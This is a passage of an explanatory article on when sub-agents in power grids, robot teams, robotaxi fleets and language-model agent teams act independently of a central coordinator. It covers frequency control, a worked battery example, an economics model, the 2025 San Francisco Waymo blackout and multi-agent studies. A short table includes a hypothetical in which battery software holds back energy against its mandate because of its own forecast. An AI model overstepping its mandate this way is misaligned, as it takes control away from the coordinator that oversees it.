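# When one sub-agent acts independently of the central coordinator in a shared physical system

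## How a coordinator and its sub-agents share control of a physical system

In power grids, vehicle fleets, teams of robots and air traffic, many units each sense and act on their own part of the system, while a coordinator, human or machine, monitors the whole system and sends them instructions. These units are the coordinator's sub-agents. A power station that takes orders from a grid control room is a sub-agent, and so is a warehouse robot that takes its route from a central computer. Sub-agents follow their instructions most of the time, but sometimes one acts on its own rule or judgement instead. Because they all work on the same physical system, its action affects the others. The subject belongs mainly to control engineering, with contributions from the theory of organisations and, recently, from work on teams of programs built on large language models.

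Systems of this kind are common. Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter (2025), in *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control*, list power networks, water and gas distribution, railways, chemical plants, drone swarms and satellite constellations. They say conventional controllers work poorly on such systems because there are too many inputs and outputs to tune together and the equipment is too far apart.

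### Feedback

Coordinators and sub-agents both work by feedback. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Introduction to Control* break feedback into three steps: a sensor measures what the system is doing, the controller compares the measurement with the desired behaviour, and the controller acts on the difference. In a car with cruise control, the driver picks a speed, and the controller reads the actual speed and opens or closes the throttle. The chosen speed is a setpoint, which is a target value, such as a speed or a power output, that comes from outside the feedback loop. In a system with a coordinator, the coordinator supplies the setpoint.

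A feedback loop can work without a computer. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, give the early example of the governor on the Watt steam engine, from the 1780s. Two weights spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and move a linkage that closes the throttle; when it slows, they fall back and the throttle opens. This keeps the engine's speed roughly constant whatever its load. Åström and Murray also warn that a badly designed loop can make a system oscillate or run away, and that tracing cause and effect one step at a time leads in a circle, because each part of a loop influences the other. Both warnings matter more when several controllers act on the same equipment.

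The simplest controllers act in proportion to the error, so they can settle with some error remaining. When a car on cruise control climbs a hill, for example, it needs extra throttle to hold its speed. A proportional controller gives extra throttle only while there is an error, so the car settles slightly below the target speed. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to Åström and Murray's textbook, describes the standard remedy, integral action. The controller adds up the error over time and keeps increasing its correction until no error remains. This flaw and its remedy explain much of how a power grid divides its work between local units and the centre.

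### Four ways to arrange the controllers

When a system has more than one controller, engineers must decide which of them communicate. Riccardi and colleagues distinguish the arrangements by this choice.

In central control, one controller, such as a single computer running a building's heating, receives every measurement and computes every action. According to *Priority-based Energy Allocation in Buildings through Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2024), a single model of the whole system performs better overall because it uses global information, but its calculation grows with the system. A controller that models only its own part has a calculation of fixed size.

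In decentralised control, each part of the system has its own controller, and the controllers exchange no information. Cars with ordinary cruise control on a motorway work this way. Each controller treats the others' actions as a disturbance, which designers generally assume stays within known bounds.

Distributed control also has no central coordinator, but neighbouring controllers exchange measurements or forecasts and adjust to one another. Traffic signals at adjacent junctions can do this by sharing how many vehicles each is about to release. Riccardi and colleagues report that for linear systems, where the effects of separate actions add up, such schemes can perform nearly as well as central control with far less computing time.

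In hierarchical control, a coordinator guides local controllers, as control rooms guide generators in a national power grid. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) does not count central systems as hierarchical if they only split their calculation into layers, because no upper controller guides a lower one.

Other authors use these words differently. The same traffic review applies "decentralized" to regional controllers that depend heavily on communication, which Riccardi and colleagues would call distributed. *Multi-Agent Model Predictive Control* (2009) bases the distinction on physical connection instead. Several separate cars make a decentralised system, and a car with another car roped to it makes a distributed one. The rope illustrates coupling, the degree to which one unit's action changes the conditions under which the others act. The physical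 link remains even if an engineer switches off the communication link, so a unit that stops responding to the coordinator still affects the others.

### The layers of grid control

Only the hierarchical arrangement has a coordinator that a sub-agent can act independently of. The power grid is a good model of this arrangement because its layers do different jobs at different speeds. The generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and the grid's frequency, 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America, measures their common speed. Frequency drops when generation falls short of demand and rises when generation exceeds it. Any unit can therefore measure the balance of the entire system at its own terminals, without receiving a message.

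Primary control uses that fact. Most generators have a governor, a descendant of Watt's device, and use droop control. Under this local rule, a unit changes its output in proportion to the change in frequency, without central instructions. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that oversees North American grid reliability, gives 5% as a typical droop setting. At that setting, a frequency error of 5%, or 3 hertz, would change a generator's output by its full capacity, and an error of 0.06 hertz would change it by 2% of capacity. In practice, a governor has a deadband, a small range of error within which it does nothing, and it can raise output only if the unit has headroom, or spare capacity.

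NERC analyzes an event on the Texas grid in which a 759-megawatt source dropped out and frequency fell by 0.118 hertz. The grid made up the loss without any order from a control room. Governors on the remaining units supplied about 581 megawatts, and demand fell by the other 178 because motors draw less power as they slow down.

Primary control stops the fall but leaves frequency low, for the same reason that the car stays slow on the hill. In secondary control, the control room's software raises the output of selected units until frequency is back on target and the governors no longer need to compensate. Tertiary control then readies reserves for the next disturbance, and over longer periods economic dispatch selects the cheapest combination of sources that meets the load. NERC gives 10 to 60 seconds for primary control, 1 to 10 minutes for secondary, and 10 minutes to hours for tertiary.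 Control is faster in microgrids, which are local networks that can operate on their own. *Bio-inspired Microgrid Management based on Brain's Sensorimotor Gating* (2025) gives milliseconds to seconds for their primary control, seconds to minutes for secondary, and minutes to hours for tertiary.

The layers also differ in who acts. *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) notes that automatic reactions can handle the primary layer, while people typically take an active part in the slower ones. A dispatcher has time to think about the next hour, but not about the next two seconds.

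Units in a microgrid need some shared signal to restore frequency and share the load in a controlled way, and a central coordinator is one way to provide it. In *Breaking the Hierarchy*, Dörfler, Simpson-Porco and Bullo (2014) analysed what happens when units rely only on their own measurements. A steeper droop response reduces the remaining frequency error, but past some point the control becomes slow and possibly unstable. Integral action at a single unit restores frequency but puts the entire imbalance on that unit, which may lack the capacity. Integral action at several units also restores frequency, but the way they divide the load then depends on their starting conditions and on later disturbances. In one design they examine that uses a shared signal, a central controller collects the frequency readings and broadcasts a single correction to all units. In another, neighbouring units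 average their corrections with each other, without a central controller. They prefer the averaging design for its flexibility, based on proofs, a simulation of a standard 37-node test network, and laboratory trials that they cite.

### One control cycle

The secondary layer of a large grid repeats the same exchange every few seconds.

The cycle begins with reports. NERC describes a data system that polls the equipment in sequence, typically every two to six seconds, for frequency, generator outputs and the power flowing across the borders of the control area. Because the readings are not all taken at the same instant, the coordinator always works from data that are slightly old and slightly inconsistent, though good enough for the purpose.

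Next the coordinator computes how far its area is out of balance. NERC's measure, the area control error, compares the actual flow across the border with the scheduled flow and then allows for the area's duty to help hold frequency. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock errors, the formula is:

area control error = (actual net flow − scheduled net flow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

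Here *B* is the area's frequency bias, its share of that duty, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz. By convention, both *B* and any inward flow are negative. In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, its bias is −50, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first bracket is −310 + 300 = −10, and the frequency term is −10 × (−50) × 0.01 = +5. The error is −5 megawatts, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more.

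The coordinator asks for more generation even though frequency is high, because the border flows show that this area is relying on its neighbours for more power than its duty to help lower frequency justifies. High frequency by itself calls for less generation, so a unit that measured only frequency would have no reason to produce more. Local and central controllers can thus reach opposite conclusions even when every sensor and calculation is correct, because they have different information. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes this as typical of networked control systems, which usually have several decision-makers, each with information that the others lack. The coordinator can lack information too, since a unit may have a hot bearing that no central screen displays.

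According to NERC, the coordinator then sends back either a pulse to raise or lower a unit's output or a setpoint in megawatts. Other systems send a price or a limit. The type of signal determines how much the sub-agent decides. A sub-agent given a setpoint of 20 kilowatts chooses only how to meet it, while one given a limit of 20 kilowatts can also choose any output from zero to 20. A sub-agent given a price decides how much to produce, and the coordinator learns the result from the next round of measurements.

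Between messages, the sub-agent holds its last setpoint and adjusts its output by droop as frequency moves. It keeps doing this if the next message never comes, and designers rely on that. *Peer-to-Peer Control of Microgrids* (2017) requires primary control to keep a microgrid stable even when the communication network fails, while the slower layers usually need at least some communication. Some freedom to act without orders is therefore part of the design, but how far it should extend is disputed.

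### Five batteries on an island

A small example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Five identical batteries supply an island grid with a load of 100 kilowatts. The coordinator sets each to 20 kilowatts. Each can deliver at most 25, so each has 5 kilowatts of headroom and the five together have 25. Each has a droop response of 50 kilowatts per hertz:

output = setpoint − 50 × (frequency − target frequency)

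Adding up the five batteries gives the frequency of the whole island. It is the relation that Dörfler and colleagues derive for any microgrid under droop control, with the example's numbers put in:

frequency error = (sum of the setpoints − load) ÷ (5 × 50)

At the start the setpoints sum to 100, the load is 100, and the error is zero. Now suppose that the islanders switch on another 10 kilowatts of equipment. The error becomes (100 − 110) ÷ 250, or −0.04 hertz. Each battery measures the drop and adds 50 × 0.04 = 2 kilowatts, and the five together cover the new load at 22 kilowatts each. Frequency stays 0.04 hertz low until the coordinator, a minute or so later, raises every setpoint to 22. The error then returns to zero, and the outputs do not change. (Real battery inverters usually apply the rule in reverse, measuring their power and adjusting their frequency, but they settle at the same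 point.)

The formula holds only while every battery has headroom. When frequency is 0.1 hertz below target, a battery reaches its maximum of 25 kilowatts and cannot increase its output. The response is also steep, since these batteries would cover their full output range over a frequency change of 0.5 hertz, compared with 3 hertz for NERC's typical generator. The example ignores inertia, deadbands, cable limits and the charge left in the batteries. Its purpose is to show how one battery that stops following its setpoint and droop rule changes the frequency for the other four.

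### Mandates and departures

Each battery has a mandate, which is the set of actions it may take without an order and the conditions on those actions. The only action allowed here is to move away from the setpoint by 50 kilowatts for each hertz of measured frequency error, up to the battery's ceiling.

A departure is an action by a sub-agent that the coordinator did not order or that contradicts its order. The term does not imply fault. When the five batteries went to 22 kilowatts against an instruction of 20, all five departed, which prevented a blackout on the island. The mandate authorised these departures. A battery that went to 22 kilowatts while the frequency was exactly on target would be making an unauthorised departure, even though its output would be the same.

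When a sub-agent acts independently of the coordinator, whether its mandate allows the action is a separate question from what caused it. The cause may be a fixed rule, a fault or intrusion, or a judgement, and any of these can produce both authorised and unauthorised actions.

| Where the action came from | The mandate allows it | The mandate does not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Frequency falls by 0.04 hertz and the battery adds 2 kilowatts | A battery still on factory settings disconnects during a dip that its mandate requires it to ride through |
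| Fault or intrusion | A sensor reads 0.02 hertz too low and the battery adds 1 kilowatt, as its rule prescribes for that reading | An intruder takes over the battery and cuts its output to zero |
| Judgement | The mandate lets the battery's software choose an hour for recharging, and it picks 3 a.m. | The software holds back energy at 6 p.m. because it forecasts a higher peak at 8 |

In the case of the faulty sensor, whether the extra kilowatt falls within the mandate depends on the mandate's wording. It does because the mandate refers to *measured* frequency, but it would not if the coordinator had written "actual frequency".

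Faults and intrusions share a row because in both cases the unit no longer works as its owner intended, but they call for different defences. Pirani and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker's knowledge. A random fault in a network of *n* units hits any given unit with probability 1/*n*, so in a large network it will probably miss the most critical one. An attacker who has studied the network will target that unit. A faulty unit also tends to send the same wrong value to all its neighbours, while an attacker on point-to-point links can send each neighbour a different one, which makes the deception harder to detect by comparing the values received.

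### What it means for a unit to decide

Whether a unit is following a fixed rule or making a judgement depends on how it selects an action internally, which varies a good deal between kinds of unit.

An under-frequency relay is the simplest case. It measures frequency and disconnects a predefined block of load when the frequency falls to a preset value. According to NERC, this happens within seconds or fractions of a second. Engineers decided which neighbourhood to cut off and at what frequency, perhaps years earlier, although people commonly say that the relay decides. If the result is bad, investigators should examine the settings those engineers chose.

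A learned policy is harder to classify. It is a function from measurements to actions, fitted by a training procedure that often tries out actions in a simulator and reinforces those that score well. Researchers have built traffic-signal controllers this way. After training, the function can be as fixed as a relay's threshold, always giving the same output for the same input. But nobody wrote it down as a rule, and engineers generally have to run it to find out what it does in an unusual state. A workable test is whether an engineer could have read the action off the unit's settings beforehand. This is possible for a relay but not for a learned policy of any significant size, so the policy's departures count as judgement, though only in a weak sense, because many such policies don't compare alternatives when they act.

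Some units do compare alternatives. In *Exploiting the Environment for Coordinating Agent Intentions*, Holvoet and Valckenaers describe factory software in which each unfinished product has an agent that plans its route through the machines. The agent queries the machines about when they could do a job and how well, and eliminates routes that would be too late, too low in quality or too expensive. It then commits to one of the remaining routes and books the machines, but it can switch if another route becomes substantially better. To say that this agent "decides" means that it represents several options, ranks them by a stated criterion and commits to one. An investigator can later inspect the options, the ranking and the commitment.

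A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model receives its instructions, the latest readings and a description of the available tools as text, and generates more text in response. Some of that text may be a command, such as one that sets a battery to 12 kilowatts, which ordinary software then executes. The agent decides on 12 kilowatts in the sense that the model generates that command rather than another. The model may write out a comparison of options first, but that comparison may not be what produced the command. It may also generate a different command if it is run again in the same situation, because these systems commonly pick each word with some randomness. The agent's mandate is also text, so it can be less exact than the numerical limits in a relay's settings.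 If the mandate is to "stay near 20 kilowatts unless the grid needs help", the model has to interpret how near is near enough and when the grid needs help.

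## How much a sub-agent should decide for itself

The designer of a mandate has to decide how much to leave to the sub-agent. The mandate for the island's batteries is narrow, with only one formula and a ceiling. The designer could narrow it further by requiring each battery to get permission before changing its output, or widen it by letting each battery choose any output that seems useful. Either change would solve some problems and create others.

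Central decisions keep the units' actions from conflicting. If one computer plans the routes of two warehouse robots, they will not enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends. If one controller schedules the five batteries, they will not all recharge in the same hour of cheap electricity and overload the cable. A coordinator can also give one unit a worse result when that helps the others, which a unit with information only about its own situation cannot determine.

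Requiring sub-agents to wait for the coordinator's permission causes delay, congestion, lost information and fragility. On a large grid, a generator that waited for an order would respond too late to stop a fall in frequency. The coordinator can handle only so many decisions at once, so requests back up when many units need one. It also lacks local knowledge that no instrument reports, such as a hot bearing in a power station. If the coordinator or its links to the units fail, every unit that needs permission to act has to stop.

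### A model of fit and mismatch

People who study companies have long disagreed about how to balance consistency with local knowledge. The historian Alfred Chandler held that only a managerial hierarchy could coordinate the units of a large firm. Alfred Sloan, the long-time head of General Motors, gave his division managers wide authority and set up committees where they could exchange information. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses a mathematical model to determine when each man is right.

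Their model is about two divisions of a company, but it also fits two robots carrying a sheet of glass. Each robot chooses a height, *d*, measured in centimetres above or below the planned height. Each also has a height at which it works best, *θ*, which depends on its arm and on the floor beneath it, and which only that robot knows. Robot 1's loss is:

loss of robot 1 = (d1 − θ1)² + δ(d1 − d2)²

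The first term is the cost of working at a height that does not suit the robot. The second is the cost of tilting the glass, and δ sets how much tilt matters compared with fit. It is a measure of coupling. Robot 2's loss has the same form, with its own *θ*. Since both robots bear the cost of the tilt, it counts twice in the total:

total loss = (d1 − θ1)² + (d2 − θ2)² + 2δ(d1 − d2)²

Suppose robot 1 works best 1 centimetre above the plan and robot 2 works best 1 centimetre below it, so θ1 = 1 and θ2 = −1, and let δ = 1. A coordinator that knows neither value sets both heights to 0. The glass is level, each robot loses 1 through poor fit, and the total loss is 2.0. The table shows the result if robot 1 then moves while robot 2 stays at 0.

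| Robot 1 moves to | Robot 1's loss | Robot 2's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (obeys) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Robot 1's departure helps the pair only if it is not too large. The best height for the pair is 1/3. If robot 1 minimized only its own loss, it would choose 1/2, which is still better for the pair than obeying. Above 2/3, the pair does worse than if robot 1 had obeyed. At 1, robot 1 has its ideal height, but it loses as much from the tilt as it lost from the poor fit when it obeyed, and robot 2's loss has doubled.

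A coordinator that knew both figures would do better still. In Alonso and colleagues' solution, it gives each robot's own condition a weight of (1 + 2δ) ÷ (1 + 4δ), here 3/5, and the other robot's condition the remaining 2/5. That puts the robots at 0.2 and −0.2, for a total loss of 1.6. Full information therefore reduces the loss by 0.4 in this example, and robot 1's move to 1/3 achieved five-sixths of that reduction without the coordinator's help.

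That result depends on robot 2 staying where it was. If robot 2 reasons the same way and moves to −1/3 at the same time, the total is 1.78, which is worse than when robot 1 moved alone. If both take the selfish step of half a centimetre, the total rises to 2.5, which is worse than if both had obeyed. A mandate that works for one unit can fail when every unit has it, unless the units know what the others are doing.

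Local knowledge is also less useful when coupling is tight. With δ = 0, the robots do not affect each other, and letting each choose its own height removes the whole loss of 2.0. With δ = 10, even a fully informed coordinator can only reduce the loss to 1.95. Tight coupling therefore seems to favour central control, because adapting to local conditions brings little benefit and risks a large loss from mismatch.

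### When the coordinator has to ask

Alonso and colleagues show that this conclusion can be wrong, because a coordinator who lacks local information has to get it from the units, which may have an interest in distorting it.

In their model, each manager puts a weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's. At λ = 1/2 he cares about both equally, and at λ = 1 only about his own. Managers report their local conditions in messages that are free to send and that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. Under centralisation, both managers report to a headquarters, which makes both decisions to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, the managers send messages to each other and each makes his own decision.

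A biased manager exaggerates in both arrangements. Headquarters will compromise between the divisions, so a manager who needs a change of 1 has a reason to ask for more. Headquarters expects this, so the manager can credibly indicate only a range, not an exact figure. The ranges get wider as conditions get further from normal, so headquarters learns least about the division whose situation is most unusual.

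As coordination becomes more important (δ rises), headquarters compromises more and responds less to each manager's report, so the managers exaggerate more. Managers who report to each other exaggerate less, because each has a stronger reason to take account of what the other will do. Under the paper's formulas, a manager with λ = 0.6 would like headquarters to believe a figure 12.5% too high when δ = 1 and 19% too high when δ = 10. He would like his fellow manager to believe a figure 26% too high when δ = 1 and 21% when δ = 10.

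Managers' reports to headquarters remain more informative than their messages to each other, but the gap shrinks as coordination becomes more important. Decentralisation also has the advantage that each manager acts directly on what he knows about his own division, without relying on messages. Alonso and colleagues prove that if λ is above 1/2 and below 17/28, about 0.61, decentralisation is better however important coordination is. At that upper limit, a manager gives his own division's profit about one and a half times as much weight as the other's. Decentralisation is also better when coordination matters little enough, however biased the managers are. Centralisation is better only when the managers are strongly biased and coordination is important.

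But the gain from decentralising can be very small. With fairly unbiased managers (λ = 0.6) and δ = 1, the formulas give an expected loss of 0.420 under decentralisation and 0.421 under centralisation, on a scale where the variances of the two local conditions have a combined weight of 1. If the managers are entirely selfish, the losses are 0.50 and 0.46, so decentralising raises the loss by about 9%. For a designer, the units' aims matter more than how tightly the units are coupled.

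How well the result applies to machines depends on where the coordinator gets its information. A grid control room reads most outputs from meters, so a generator's owner has little chance to exaggerate them. But it may have to rely on battery owners to say how much charge they can spare, and the model applies well there. The model also assumes that headquarters can't commit in advance to how it will use the reports. Engineers can often write such a commitment into the coordinator's software, and in theory central control then does at least as well as letting sub-agents decide. The model also leaves out how long a decision takes and any limit on how many decisions the centre can make, both of which were important in San Francisco in December 2025.

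### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and blocked traffic.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, however, a car asks remote staff to confirm its choice before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

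Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reproduces text messages in which the mayor, Daniel Lurie, told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of her cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m., told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in groups. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that every location the mayor had reported was clear.

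Figures from a City Hall hearing the following March help explain the backlog. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for the company's entire fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 per staff member on duty. That staffing level can be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help and they need it at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars can meet the same problem within minutes.

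A queue of this kind gets worse abruptly. Suppose each check takes 30 seconds, so 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. At 130 requests a minute, the cars wait briefly. At 150, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and each new request takes more than four minutes to answer. An increase of about 15% in requests is enough to make the system fail, even if every car and staff member behaves as before.

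The stalled cars were following their mandate, which required them to wait for confirmation in certain cases. The problem was that the mandate was too narrow for the conditions.

A competing explanation, reported by CBS News, is that the city's 5G network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Most of them pulled over and parked, but the city had 63 reports of cars stopped in junctions, awaiting instructions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also stresses the danger of losing contact with remote staff. More staff would relieve a backlog, which is a bottleneck, but would not help with a broken link, which is a single point of failure. A car allowed to finish the crossing on its own would have been less exposed to either problem.

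Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. At a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January 2026, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). He declined to say how many cars had stalled because of slow confirmations, and SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that he called the number a trade secret. The explanation that central checking caused the stalls therefore rests largely on Waymo's own account.

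Experts disagree about whether to let the cars decide more for themselves or to strengthen the remote operations that support them. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection, but that regulators had insisted on one. He said less human interference would make the cars safer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, quoted in Cyprus Mail, said that remote staff exist for moments when the automatic system does not respond as it should. She wants federal rules that require backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

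Waymo has mostly taken the first course. It announced an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it later said the update was in place. The centre still has a role because it can detect that a whole district has lost power, which a single car can't. But it now sends that information to the cars instead of responding to a request from each one, so its work no longer grows with the number of junctions.

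California's regulators have been more concerned with the centre. Soon after the outage, the Department of Motor Vehicles told reporters that it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety, accountability and responsiveness. A company can combine the two approaches by reducing the number of questions and answering the rest faster.

The cars have had other problems since then. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the mayor asked the state for standards covering emergencies and major events, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. In November the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop driving on California's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) connects that order with encounters in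 construction zones. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how, in the same week, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Permission to decide would not have helped those cars, because they could not deal with the water, and a wider mandate is useful only for decisions that the sub-agent can make well.

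### Measurements on teams of language-model agents

Researchers can give the same task to teams of language-model agents that differ only in their organisation and see what changes. This is close to repeating a blackout with a different mandate, which a city can't do.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of this kind discussed here. The current version covers 260 configurations, up from 180 in the first, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one set of tasks. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, a language-model agent called the orchestrator acts as coordinator, dividing the task and reviewing the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they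 agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents. All of them had the same tools and total computing budget, so a team that used more of it on messages had less left for the task.

The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change in success when a team did the same work.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
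| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office software | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

No arrangement is best for every task, and the structure of the task explains much of the difference. In the financial task, one agent can study company filings while another follows the news, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, however, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. The orchestrator still split it, assigning one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Averaged over all tasks and all kinds of team, using a team instead of a single agent lowered the success rate by 0.3%.

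Most discussion of central control in this study concerns errors. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate, from the record of each run, the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not how many times more mistakes the teams made. A simpler measure, which they put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. The overall success rates imply about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for centralised and decentralised ones. Checking by an orchestrator or another agent does seem to help, but the effect on final results is modest. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer predicted performance by itself.

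Coordination greatly increased the number of turns per task, from about 7 for a single agent to 26 for a decentralised team, 28 for a centralised team and 44 for a hybrid team. The best-supported result is that a team adds little when a single agent's success rate is already above about 45%. In centralised teams doing web research, strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator outperformed weak sub-agents under a strong one, for models from all three companies in the study.

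*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares five fixed arrangements ranging from central to local control. Every arrangement uses the same language model and the same five agents, but a setting that runs from 0 to 1 varies. At 0, a central planner receives the whole task, assigns the work and reviews it. At 1, the task goes to a network in which each agent may do the work, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator divides the task into units and sends each one at random to the planner or the network. From 0 to 0.5, the units are small and the share sent to the network rises from none to all. Above 0.5, the units are larger and the share rises from none to all again.

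They tested fifteen settings on five sets of reasoning problems, one of them in two versions. The best setting was different almost every time, and in five of the six comparisons it was an intermediate one. On a set of hard reasoning puzzles, full local control reached 95% accuracy and full central control 22%. On competition mathematics, full central control reached 62% and full local control 48%, but a setting of 0.6 did better than both at 67%.

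That count is weaker evidence for a balanced mix than it looks. Thirteen of the fifteen settings were intermediate, so an intermediate one would come first about five times in six even if the setting made no difference. Some of the gaps are too large for chance alone. On a set of graduate-level questions, the best intermediate setting scored 73% and both extremes scored about 55%. But Peng and colleagues warn that the mixing may not be the cause. One of the five winning settings sent every unit to the network, and another sent nearly every unit to the planner. In both cases, a coordinator had first divided the task. On the reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose from 22% at a setting of 0 to 75% at 0.0001. Both settings leave almost everything with the planner, but at 0.0001 the task is divided first.

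Accuracy in the experiment also varied more from run to run when the units were larger, by a factor of 1.1 to 4 depending on the problems. Peng and colleagues suggest that an agent with a broader assignment has more choices to make, so small early differences can lead to different outcomes. In a physical system, this variation could matter as much as average accuracy, because the other sub-agents have to prepare for the worst case.

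Neither study involved a physical system. The agents shared files and messages, but one agent's mistake did not change the grid frequency or block the road for the others, and no task had to be finished within seconds. The results are useful for deciding how to divide a task, but they offer little guidance on how much freedom to give a language-model agent that controls a battery.

### Perrow's dilemma

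The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems may need more central control and more local control at the same time. His argument relies on two properties, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in between. This meaning of coupling is broader than the one defined earlier, because it also covers time and headroom.

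A complex system needs local control, because no central plan covers unexpected events and the people closest to them have to investigate and improvise. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time to investigate and everyone has to carry out prescribed steps immediately. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that no organisation can meet both demands at once, and that serious accidents in such systems are therefore rare but unavoidable.

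A power grid is not a counterexample, even though its governors act locally within seconds while its control room acts centrally over minutes. A governor under droop control carries out a response that engineers prescribed years earlier, which is what Perrow meant by central control. Such a response deals with the tight coupling but not the complexity. In San Francisco, the designers had likewise foreseen a dark traffic signal, but their rule did not cover hundreds of cars meeting dark signals and sending queries about them at the same time.

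The main reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, including air traffic control and the flight operations of aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations changed their structure as conditions changed. In quiet periods a carrier worked as a strict hierarchy, but when aircraft were landing in quick succession, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant skill, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on the deck had the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone first, so such a halt was a departure that the mandate authorised. The organisational theorist Karl Weick added that this freedom depends on first centralising people's assumptions through long training,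 so that people who decide separately still make compatible choices.

The reply has weaknesses. The Berkeley researchers picked organisations that already had good safety records, so their studies can't establish that shifting authority produced those records. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan found a long series of close calls in the American nuclear weapons system, even though it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Carriers also train their crews constantly, at an expense few operators of machines would accept.

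The sailor's authority is also easier to grant than most because he may stop the flights but not start them, and an unnecessary stop usually causes little more than a delay. In many shared physical systems, stopping is riskier. A robotaxi that stops in a junction can block a fire truck, and a generator that disconnects when frequency dips makes the dip deeper for every other unit.

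## What leads a sub-agent to act on its own

There are six common reasons a sub-agent acts alone on a particular occasion: a lost or late link to the coordinator, a protective rule in the unit itself, an objective that differs from the system's, an incorrect model of the system, an intrusion, and a judgement that the order is wrong. All six can look alike from the control room, because in each case the metered output differs from what the coordinator requested. They differ in what information reaches the unit and how the unit uses it. The five batteries on the island can illustrate each one.

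### Six causes

When messages stop arriving, a unit can't distinguish a failed link from a coordinator with nothing new to send. Designers therefore often have the coordinator send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, so that a missing heartbeat means a lost link. The unit then follows a rule written in advance, such as holding the last setpoint, moving to a safe default or shutting down. Suppose the island's load rises to 110 kilowatts and the coordinator raises every setpoint to 22, but the message doesn't reach battery 3, which keeps its old setpoint of 20. The setpoints now sum to 108, and frequency settles 0.008 hertz low. Under the droop rule, battery 3 produces 20.4 kilowatts and the others produce 22.4 each.

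A late message can be worse than a lost one, because the unit treats an old order as new. If the load drops back to 100 and battery 3 receives the order to go to 22 after the order to return to 20, it raises its output when it should stay at 20. A timestamp on each order would let the battery discard the old one.

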